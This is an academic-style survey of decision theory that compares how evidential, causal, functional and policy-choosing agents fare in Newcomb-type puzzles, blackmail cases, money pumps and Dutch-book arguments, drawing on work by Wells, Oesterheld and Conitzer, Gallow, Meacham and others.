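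The agent will therefore buy no matter what it sees. Before looking, it regards buying as a mistake, so it pays the $2,000 and then takes the box for free. It loses an average of $1,000 each time. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

Some philosophers hold that if a theory gives strange results only for agents who can't bind themselves, the results don't count against it. Wells replies that CDT agents in this case can't bind themselves either, yet they do well. Since both agents share this inability, it can't explain why only one of them loses money.

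Weatherson (2024) reports in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that Ahmed has called the comparison unfair, because the two agents expect different things of their later selves and so start with different evidence. Weatherson answers that the two also start Newcomb's problem with different expectations about box B, and evidentialists are happy to compare their winnings there. His defense of the comparison seems right. Even if the comparison were unfair, the EDT agent could still see that it is paying $2,000 to avoid a free look at a light.

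### Ignorance that other people can see

Ignorance can help someone because other people behave differently towards a person who doesn't know something. Game theorists call this strategic ignorance. In mechanical blackmail, the agent could arrange, before the blackmailer makes her forecast, for the post office to return all the agent's letters unopened. If she knows about the arrangement, she knows that the agent will never read her demand, so she doesn't start the program. A CDT agent would pay up to $1,000 for this, the amount it would otherwise hand over. But once the program is running, the same arrangement would cost it $1,000,000.

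Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because whether the agent can read its letters affects whether anyone threatens it. It also doesn't apply to testing a match by lighting it, because the test uses up the match. In Optional Newcomb, by contrast, the predictor has acted before the agent decides whether to pay, and the agent's ignorance affects only its own behaviour.

Private information can also hurt someone who gives it away by acting on it. Weatherson describes a game in which a player sees a fair coin toss and then announces "up" or "down". An opponent who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. He is also an almost perfect predictor of the player's policy, and he guesses at random when the announcement tells him nothing. The player's payoffs are:

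| Coin and announcement | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, saying "up" is better. After tails, an EDT player reasons that the opponent will have predicted whichever announcement it makes. It expects an average of 34 from saying "up", because the opponent will then guess at random, and 44 from saying "down". It therefore says "down" after tails and "up" after heads, which always reveals how the coin landed, and it averages 42 per game. A player who always says "up" averages 127, mostly because the opponent sometimes guesses tails when the coin landed heads.

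If the EDT player could wear a blindfold that the opponent knew about, it would have no coin result to reveal. It would say "up" and average 127, so the blindfold is worth 85 to it. Causal decision theorists disagree about this game. On Gallow's version of CDT, the player says "up" after tails as well and needs no blindfold. On some other versions, it says "down" after tails and would benefit from a blindfold as much as the EDT player would.

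An agent that chooses by policy can watch the coin toss and still say "up" every time. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never give information a negative value, and a simple argument supports this for agents that choose whole policies. An informed agent can follow any plan open to an uninformed one by ignoring what it knows. The argument assumes that others respond to the agent's policy and not to its knowledge itself. If a predictor rewarded people simply for not having looked, any kind of agent would have a reason not to look.

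In Optional Newcomb, an agent can avoid the fee by taking only box B whatever it sees, and it then averages $990,000. But one time in a hundred it will see that box B is empty and still leave the $1,000 behind, which is why Wells calls this behaviour insane. Unlike in Drescher's version of the transparent problem, the agent can't safely make an exception for an empty box. If it would take one box when it sees the million and both when box B is empty, the predictor will be right whether or not she fills box B, so her reliability no longer gives her a reason to fill it.

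### A warning that no decision depends on

In Optional Newcomb, paying the fee at least leads to a different choice later. Isaacs and Levinstein designed their Torture case to remove that justification. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds with a coloured light. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10% probability. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed.

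Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will show red in any later round. The captors erase his memory after each decision, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged in the first. A rigged light is no evidence about the coin, so his probability of torture is lower, somewhere between 50% and 90% depending on how likely he thinks he is to be in the second round. John cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so he pays if he follows EDT.

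To get an exact figure, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. Suppose John sees a dim red light. Out of 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads, these are the numbers who would see one:

| | If they never pay | If they always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Will be tortured | 900 | 945 |
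| Will be released | 100 | 145 |
| Share facing torture | 90% | 86.7% |

Rigging the device adds 45 red lights to each group. This makes a red light weaker evidence of torture but saves no one, since 1,000 prisoners are tortured in both columns. Yet John's probability of torture is 3.3 percentage points lower if he pays. He pays at most twice, so he accepts the price if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. If torture were as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, he would pay his captors at least $16,500 for each rigging.

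The example includes the brightness coin because of a dispute about self-locating belief, or belief about where or when one is in the world. On one view, the Relevance Limiting Thesis, such beliefs can't affect how likely John thinks torture is. On seeing red, he would then learn only that he sees red at least once. Paying doesn't change the chance of that, and his probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, so even an EDT agent wouldn't pay the dollar.

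Most philosophers reject the thesis, but the case does not depend on it. Because of the second coin, John can see a dim red light at most once, so learning that he is seeing one now is equivalent to learning that he sees one at some point. John has two rounds of experience whatever happens, so the case also avoids the disagreement about simulated readers of the termite letter, which concerned how to compare worlds containing different numbers of observers. For readers who think that memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

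They consider the case worse for EDT than Optional Newcomb because John has no later decision to protect. They also see an advantage in John needing only to predict himself, since nobody can object that the predictor is too exotic. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because what John learns about the light depends on what he actually does in the other round, whatever inclinations he notices in himself. They concede that requiring him to choose only acts he could ratify would probably change the verdict.

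John is an unusual prisoner, since he forgets each round yet is sure of his own consistency. Isaacs and Levinstein say that they assume this certainty only for simplicity, and that the argument works without it. The memory loss matters more, because if John knew he was in the first round, paying would leave his probability of torture at 90%, and he would keep his money.

They compare him to a migraine sufferer whose biotech company warns her the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false alarms at random, so that each warning is less worrying. Under EDT, she wouldn't buy this service, because it doesn't reduce her chance of a migraine. But once a warning has arrived, she would be glad to learn that she had bought it. John pays his dollar for the same kind of good news, since paying now is evidence that he also paid in a round he has forgotten.

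CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, because neither the payment nor the procedure behind it affects how the coin landed. An EDT agent that chose its policy before the first light would also refuse, because always paying costs $1.09 on average and leaves the chance of torture at 50%.

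## Series of choices that end in a sure loss

A homeowner whose policy is to pay for the termite letter loses money on average, but not in every case, because with a perfect predictor the policy costs nothing extra when the house is infested. Evidentialists can dispute the average loss, since they and their critics disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. A sure loss is harder for them to dispute, because it means that another plan available to the agent would have left it better off however the world turned out.

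Whether an agent suffers a sure loss depends partly on how it predicts its own later choices. A naive agent judges each offer assuming it will later choose whatever it now thinks best. A foreseeing agent works out what it will later choose and takes that as given when judging the offer. Foresight sometimes protects an agent, but it can also lead the agent to pay a fee, which is a sure loss, to avoid a loss that was only likely.

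### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict.

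If the buyer takes a box, the seller probably predicted this and left that box empty. The box has a 25% chance of holding money, so buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT and FDT agents calculate this value for both boxes and buy neither.

A CDT agent holds the forecast fixed while it compares its options. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities it gives to the seller having forecast no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 holds money unless she forecast box 1, so its chance of being full is 1 − *p*₁. For box 2 the chance is 1 − *p*₂. The two chances add up to

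2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ = 1 + *p*₀,

which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a 50% chance or better of being full, and buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The CDT agent buys it and loses 25 cents on average. This holds for any values of *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂, so a long record of losses to the same seller wouldn't change the advice.

The calculation ignores that buying the box indicates the seller probably predicted the purchase. After paying the dollar, the CDT agent takes this into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

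The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. A CDT agent will buy one of the two boxes, so the seller could predict the right one half the time by guessing. If she can do any better, she can choose a prize that attracts the buyer and still makes her a profit. At 55% accuracy, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 works. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost.

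### Twenty cents to be left alone

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer still has a one-in-four chance of ending up $2 richer. The seller might try to remove that chance by offering a refund after the sale, less a ten-cent fee. The buyer now values its box at 75 cents, which is less than the refund, so it would rather return the box. A naive buyer therefore buys the box, returns it and is certain to lose ten cents. A buyer that foresees the refund offer may decline to buy, because it can see that buying would only lose it ten cents.

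Oesterheld and Conitzer catch the foreseeing buyer by moving the fee to the front. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she won't offer them at all. She doesn't try to forecast its answer to this, and the buyer can't bind itself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. These are the possible results:

| Plan | She forecast no purchase | She forecast box 1 | She forecast box 2 |
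|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Decline, then buy box 1 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline, then buy box 2 | $2 | $2 | −$1 |
| Decline, then buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On Monday, a CDT agent predicts its Tuesday choice as it would any other future event. It expects to buy a box and expects the seller to have forecast which one, so it calculates an expected loss of 25 cents from declining Monday's offer and pays the 20 cents instead. Buying nothing on either day would have left it 20 cents better off, whatever the seller had forecast. A naive CDT agent would decline on Monday, buy on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. The agent with foresight loses five cents less on average, but its loss is certain.

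The agent observes nothing between the two days, so updating can't cause the loss. On Monday it treats a purchase on Tuesday as evidence about the forecast, as any bystander would. On Tuesday the purchase is its own current act, and CDT doesn't treat that as evidence. Only Tuesday's reasoning has to be causal, since an EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

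Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller can win without knowing more than the buyer, because a separate predictor could fill the boxes and pass them to the seller, who never looks inside.

### Paying a postman to stop a letter

Combining the termite letter with Oesterheld and Conitzer's opt-out fee gives a similar trap for EDT agents that update. The combination is original to this report. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the house has a 10% chance of termites, and the agent knows a letter may be coming. A postman offers to block it for $500.

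| Plan | Sound house | Termites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the letter blocked | −$500 | −$1,000,500 | −$100,500 |
| Leave it, then pay if it comes | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$100,900 |
| Leave it, then refuse if it comes | $0 | −$1,000,000 | −$100,000 |

The agent prefers the last plan, but it foresees that it would pay once it had the letter. Of the other two plans, blocking the letter is better, so the agent pays the postman. Whether or not it has termites, it ends up $500 worse off than if it had refused everyone.

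More generally, if the probability of termites is *p*, the agent accepts any fee below (1 − *p*) × $1,000 and loses the whole fee in every state. The scheme works nearly as well with a fallible predictor. If she is right 99% of the time, the agent will pay the postman up to $892.

A naive EDT agent assumes it will refuse to pay the predictor, so it turns the postman away, but then it pays the predictor if the letter comes. As with the 20 cents, an agent that foresees its own choice loses less on average but is certain to lose money.

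A CDT agent ignores the postman because it knows it would refuse to pay for the letter, and an EDT agent ignores the seller's opt-out because it knows it wouldn't buy a box. The two traps therefore depend on different mistakes. The CDT agent ignores real evidence about the forecast, while the EDT agent pays for evidence about something it can't affect, only because it expects to update on a letter.

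Oesterheld and Conitzer consider inconsistency over time more excusable when something happens between the two decisions. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines it but not afterwards, because by then doing so can no longer influence the predictor. An EDT agent changes its mind when it sees into the transparent boxes. In the opt-out case, nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. By this standard the EDT homeowner has the better excuse, since a letter would have arrived. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that people often defend such changes of mind by arguing that they can't be used to build a Dutch book, and EDT can't be defended this way because of the postman's fee.

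### Coins and stable choices

The buyer could avoid an expected loss by picking a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. It would then have at least a 50% chance of finding $3 whatever she forecast, for an average profit of at least 50 cents. But a buyer following CDT never prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks better. It may toss a coin when the boxes look equally good, but it can also settle such ties alphabetically and still follow CDT. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause the buyer to lose its dollar, so a buyer following CDT wouldn't toss it, and the original argument applies again.

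If a buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly, however it reasons. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this example to answer a possible defence of CDT, that a rational agent is never predictable. The defence would imply that no such program could follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

They are more interested in a buyer that doesn't commit to one set of probabilities. Such a buyer might consider one set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. It would then buy neither box. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better on any probabilities. This seems to fix the problem with little change to causal decision theory, although it means giving up the usual rule of maximising a single expected value.

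In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that CDT evaluates the boxes by what the agent believed before it began to deliberate. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent may choose an option only if it has the highest expected value at the moment of choice. No option in the Adversarial Offer meets this condition, because an agent about to buy either box thinks the other is probably full, and an agent about to buy nothing thinks both are probably full. The agent should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to opt out.

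If the agent can foresee it, Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that the norms of rationality give no verdict. An agent that for some reason expects to buy a box anyway should then pay the 20 cents. He doesn't regard this as CDT's fault, because CDT never recommended buying. This reasonably answers the charge that CDT recommends a sure loss, but it leaves the agent without advice on Tuesday, when the agent has to act.

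### The sixty-dollar swap

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle* (2022), gives a case that Schwarz's version of CDT doesn't avoid. The agent may take one of three boxes. A predictor has forecast which one it will end up with, and has filled them accordingly:

| Her forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

If an amount is negative, the agent must pay it. She names the right box 80% of the time and each wrong box 10% of the time.

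Suppose the agent picks box A, and an assistant then offers to exchange it for box B for $60, with box C no longer available. The agent will end up with A or B, so there is a 90% chance that the forecaster predicted one of those two. In either case, B holds $100 more than A. In the remaining 10% of cases, B holds $200 less. Under CDT, the expected gain from the swap is therefore 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, so the agent pays the $60, even though it could have picked box B for free at the start.

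The agent may know in advance that whichever box it picks, the assistant will offer the next one round the circle for $60 and it will accept. No first choice avoids this, because the boxes are arranged symmetrically. Whatever the forecast was, the agent ends up with $60 less than if it had chosen its final box at once. An EDT agent expects to break even with any of the boxes, so it keeps the one it has.

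The agent can also lose money by paying a fee before it chooses. Suppose it can take box A or leave it, and if it leaves A, it chooses between B and C. By the same reasoning as before, a CDT agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. It foresees that it will pick C if it leaves A, so it takes A. Now suppose it can pay $60 beforehand to be offered B first, and then A or C if it leaves B. It foresees that it will pick A if it leaves B, so it would take B. Since B seems worth $70 more to it than A, it pays the $60. But it could have had B for free by leaving A and then choosing B.

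Gallow, who defends these choices, calls the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". He compares an agent that can't bind its later self to a group of people who can't coordinate, where choices that are each rational can leave the group worse off. Schwarz objects that such tragedies require members with different aims, whereas this agent wants as much money as possible at both stages. He thinks people who all cared only about the common total would never produce a tragedy of the commons.

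His own explanation is that the set-up favours EDT agents, in a subtler way than Newcomb's problem does. If an EDT agent picks box A, the predictor has probably foreseen that the agent will keep it, so the box holds $0. If a CDT agent picks box A, the predictor has probably foreseen the swap, so the box holds a bill for $100 that the agent must pay, and exchanging it for an empty box is worth $60.

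This explains why the swap looks right at the moment of choice, but not why the agent should be content with the whole series, since it could have saved $60 under every forecast by taking the second box first. Two-boxers rely on much the same thought when they say that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse for them than some identifiable alternative. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. A causal decision theorist who accepts the swap needs a reason to apply the principle only to single acts.

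### Disputed cases against EDT

Causal decision theorists have looked for cases in which EDT agents lose money and CDT agents don't. Arntzenius proposed a series of bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the Yankees win 90% of the time. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor tells it whether it will win its bet. Whichever it hears, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, since it wins $2 rather than $1 or loses $1 rather than $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while always betting on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

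Wells accepts the reply that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before the announcement, the agent expects to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet recommend that bet. After the announcement, EDT recommends the bet, but among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do better.

Wells then adds the option of paying a fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. An EDT agent pays it and backs the Yankees. Whatever happens in the games, it ends up worse off by the fee than if it had backed the Yankees and ignored the predictor. But a CDT agent that looks ahead also pays. If it hears that it will lose and is confident that it will back the Yankees, it must also be confident that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. It therefore can't count on backing the Yankees every time, so it pays for the predictor's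 silence. The fee turns the bets into a sure loss, but because both agents pay it, the loss doesn't favour either theory.

Wells's own case, in which an EDT agent pays $2,000 not to see a light, does separate them. The agent then takes the box for free and gains $4,000 or loses $6,000, depending on how the coin landed. If it had kept its $2,000 and still taken the box for free, it would have gained $6,000 or lost $4,000. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent that sees the light on values buying at about $2,900 and taking the box for free at about $2,700. If the light is off, the figures are about −$3,700 and −$3,900. The agent would buy in both cases, so it pays not to see the light.

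Ahmed's reply to Wells, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described a single problem in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents despite having the same opportunities. It derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. It also offers a new case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities and do worse. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that Wells's comparison is unfair, while Weatherson defends it.

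This dispute is about whether one agent's winnings can be compared with another's. The sure-loss objection instead compares the EDT agent's result with what the same agent would have had, given the same coin toss, if it had kept its $2,000 and taken the box for free. An evidentialist can still reply that the agent couldn't have trusted itself to do that. But Gallow needs the same reply for the $60 swap, and he concedes that anyone who rejects EDT because of Wells's case must also reject his kind of CDT.

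### Bets in coloured rooms

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) presents a sure loss that requires no predictor. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of a half or a third. Rachael Briggs had offered a proof that no Dutch book exists against an EDT agent that answers "a half". The proof assumed that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

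In Conitzer's variant, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and the only thing that can differ is the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before she goes to sleep, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin shows "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if it shows "opposite". If she accepts everything, she loses 2 in every case:

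| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet before sleeping | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The opening bet is worth 1 on average, so EDT and CDT agents both take it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out only the last row, and both sides in the original dispute should agree that the other three are equally likely. A CDT agent values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An EDT agent takes its acceptance as evidence that it accepts in the black room too, since nothing but the colour differs. It therefore counts both winning bets when the coin shows "opposite":

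2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

It accepts, and by the same reasoning it accepts in a black room. Before going to sleep, it would have valued always accepting the waking bets at −3. In the white room, it counts the gains from its bets in black rooms but leaves out the last row, the only case in which it loses 24 by betting in a black room.

Beauty could escape the sure loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that a brain examination might have shown her that room colour plays no part in her decisions. He also compares her to an observer who sees Kim treat someone on Kim's left kindly, and who would be wrong to infer nothing about how Kim treats people on her right. The bookmaker has no hidden advantage, because he can sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty.

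The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking when the room would have been white and the other when it would have been black. If both follow EDT, they lose 2 from their joint account. He acknowledges that a loss shared between two people is weaker evidence of irrationality, but these two want exactly the same thing.

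He also concedes that his argument doesn't cover cases in which an act is evidence about the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's decision, and suggests that evidentialists might retreat to a version of EDT restricted to those cases. The blocked letter would still be a problem for that version, because paying is evidence about the condition of the house.

### Why policy choice avoids sure losses

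An agent that chooses by policy can't fall into traps of this kind. Take a list of states *s* whose probabilities P(*s*) are the same whichever plan the agent follows, and let V(*g*, *s*) be the result of plan *g* in state *s*. Policy choice ranks plans by the sum Σ P(*s*) × V(*g*, *s*). Suppose that another available plan, *h*, does better than *g* in every state. The difference between their values is

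Σ P(*s*) × [V(*h*, *s*) − V(*g*, *s*)].

Every term in square brackets is positive. The probabilities are nonnegative and add up to one, so at least one is positive. The sum is therefore greater than zero, so *h* ranks above *g* and policy choice doesn't select *g*.

For the homeowner, *g* is paying the postman and *h* is refusing both the postman and the predictor. The foreseeing EDT agent never makes this comparison, because it knows that it wouldn't carry out *h* once the letter came. It rules out *h* and picks the best remaining option. An agent that follows whatever plan it chose beforehand can still consider *h*. The same applies to Wells's coin toss, where *h* is skipping the fee and taking the box for free.

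The proof applies only to states whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's plan. An agent choosing a policy before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast may plan to take one box, although two boxes pay more whether box B is full or empty, because the chance that it is full depends on the plan. The proof therefore doesn't apply to those two states. It does apply to termites, since everyone agrees that plans for dealing with letters don't affect them. The 20-cent opt-out doesn't need the condition, since opting out always costs 20 cents and buying nothing always costs nothing. The condition holds for the $60 swap because picking B at once and swapping A for B both end with box B, so the predictor's forecasts are equally likely under either plan.

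An agent that avoids sure losses can still make purchases that lose money on average. A CDT agent that chooses its policy on Monday won't pay the 20 cents. But the seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the agent still treats that forecast as fixed, plans to buy a box and loses 25 cents on average. The proof rules out only sure losses, and this isn't one because a buyer sometimes gains $2.

It also covers only what a single agent can plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision. The couple share a bank account, their beliefs and their decision theory. If he is going to buy a box on Tuesday, her plan can't stop him, and paying the 20 cents is the best she can do. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know how a policy-choosing version of CDT should deal with this. The problem doesn't arise for couples who follow EDT, because the husband wouldn't buy a box.

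The table below sets these traps beside the earlier ones.

| Exploit | Who falls for it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Threats sent to predicted payers | Updating EDT and CDT agents | They treat the threat as settled when they choose |
| Threats based on an agent's old code | CDT agents, even if they choose by policy | They treat the old copy's answer as independent of their own |
| The termite letter | Updating EDT agents | The letter makes paying look like evidence of a sound house |
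| Fees to block the letter, keep box B shut or hide the light | Updating EDT agents that foresee their later choices | They expect new evidence to change their choice for the worse |
| Rigging the warning light | Updating EDT agents | Paying now is evidence of having paid before, which makes the warning less alarming |
| Bets in coloured rooms | Updating EDT agents | They count bets in the other room but leave out a case where those bets lose |
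| Two boxes at $1 each | CDT agents, even if they choose by policy | They ignore what buying a box reveals about the forecast |
| The 20-cent opt-out | CDT agents that choose one act at a time and foresee buying | They pay to prevent their own later purchase |
| The $60 swap | CDT agents that choose one act at a time | Whichever box they hold, the next one looks better |

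## Choosing a policy in advance and what it costs

Most of those traps work because the agent prefers one plan before the letter arrives or the box opens, and afterwards prefers an act that departs from that plan. An agent that chooses by policy keeps to its earlier preference. It plans to refuse the termite letter's demand, and it still refuses after the letter arrives. Because it doesn't expect to react badly to the letter, it won't pay the postman to withhold it. For the same reason, it won't pay to keep a box shut or a light hidden.

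A CDT agent that chooses by policy still falls into two of the traps, the threats based on its old code and the two boxes at $1 each. The outcome therefore also depends on how an agent works out what a plan would achieve, and the versions of policy choice differ on this.

### Versions of the rule

Wei Dai described the idea in August 2009 in a post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though according to the online *Timeline of decision theory* he did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". He asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output, Y. In McAllister's statement of the theory, the algorithm scores every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs by

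EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E).

E ranges over the ways events could go, M(*f*, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements *f*, and U(E) is the utility the agent assigns to E. X doesn't appear in the sum, so an agent that remembers the best mapping never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

Scoring whole mappings corrected a flaw in Dai's first version, which picked an output only for the input the agent had actually received. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if they press different buttons. If each copy looks for the best output for its own number, nothing determines which copy presses which button. A mapping solves this problem by assigning a button to each number.

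Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrived at a similar rule from academic philosophy. His cohesive decision theory has an agent do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, whether or not it ever had the chance. It ranks strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*).

CS is the proposition that the agent follows a particular strategy, *w* is a possible world, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder that can be read as conditioning, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or causally, which gives a causal version. In both versions, the agent ignores its observations only when ranking strategies. It can still learn, because a strategy takes the agent's current beliefs as an input. For example, it will carry an umbrella when the sky is dark.

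Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, is the view that an agent should carry out a plan it has adopted even if it would now prefer to do something else. This applies only if the agent actually adopted the plan, whereas Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory requires no earlier commitment, foresight or willpower. Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker is unconscious when the driver finds him, and she judges from his face that he is the sort of person who would pay. He wakes up in the city having planned nothing, so resolute choice doesn't require him to pay the $1,000, but cohesive decision theory does.

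When there is a plan, resolute choice can be stricter than cohesive decision theory. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers her all of them within two minutes. If she takes infinitely many, he has her expelled from Eden, and she loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains a little by taking the next one, so under EDT or CDT she takes them all and ends up at −9. Stopping after any finite number would be better, but stopping one piece later would always be slightly better than that, so there is no best plan. Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop somewhere, while resolute choice requires her to stop if stopping was her plan.

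Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory makes some odd recommendations. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at her local bar if she stayed sober, but believes that she would drink if she went. The theory recommends that she go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

FDT resembles cohesive decision theory when applied to policies, but it has its own account of how a plan can make a difference to a forecast.

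| Version | Must the agent have made a plan? | When a plan makes a difference to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| UDT and FDT | No | When the predictor computes the agent's procedure |
| Cohesive, evidential | No | When following the plan is evidence about the forecast |
| Cohesive, causal | No | When following the plan would help cause the forecast |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Depends on the theory the agent used to make the plan |

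Whether an agent is protected depends on that last column. Meacham notes that if Newcomb's predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, even a CDT agent that could bind itself would take both boxes, because nothing it did could have caused the forecast. The causal version fails in retro blackmail for much the same reason.

FDT has trouble with other predictors. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines one who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and who forecasts by nationality. She computes nobody's procedure, so on the natural reading FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore recommends two boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. (The example is less telling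 if agents know where they come from, since their choice then adds no evidence about their nationality and an EDT agent would take both boxes too.)

He also doubts that there is always a fact about what a system is computing. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function if it means "positive" there. What the foreign calculator computes therefore depends on how people read its display, and he thinks whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure depends on interpretation in the same way. FDT's defenders would need an account of computation that rules out the unwanted readings, and they don't have one yet.

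### Could an updating agent get the same results?

Some philosophers would rather keep updating and revise what the agent believes about its own situation. If the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent, then an agent looking at the boxes might be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with a perfect predictor and a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is real, taking one box loses it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

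0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent gets this result from ordinary causation, without FDT's logical causes.

Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time by supposing that she tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill box B. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and decides based on the simulation's choice. The agent therefore faces the boxes once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A "halfer" agent, which thinks heads and tails are still equally likely, has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. A "thirder" gives equal weight to all three situations it might be in, which makes the chance 1/3.

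With a million dollars at stake, the thirder and the halfer both take one box, but with smaller prizes they can disagree. Suppose box B holds either *Z* or nothing. One-boxing is the better policy if 0.75*Z* is greater than 0.25*Z* + $1,000, so *Z* must be above $2,000. The thirder compares *Z*/3 with two-thirds of $1,000 and gets the same threshold. The halfer compares *Z*/4 with three-quarters of $1,000, so it takes both boxes unless *Z* is above $3,000.

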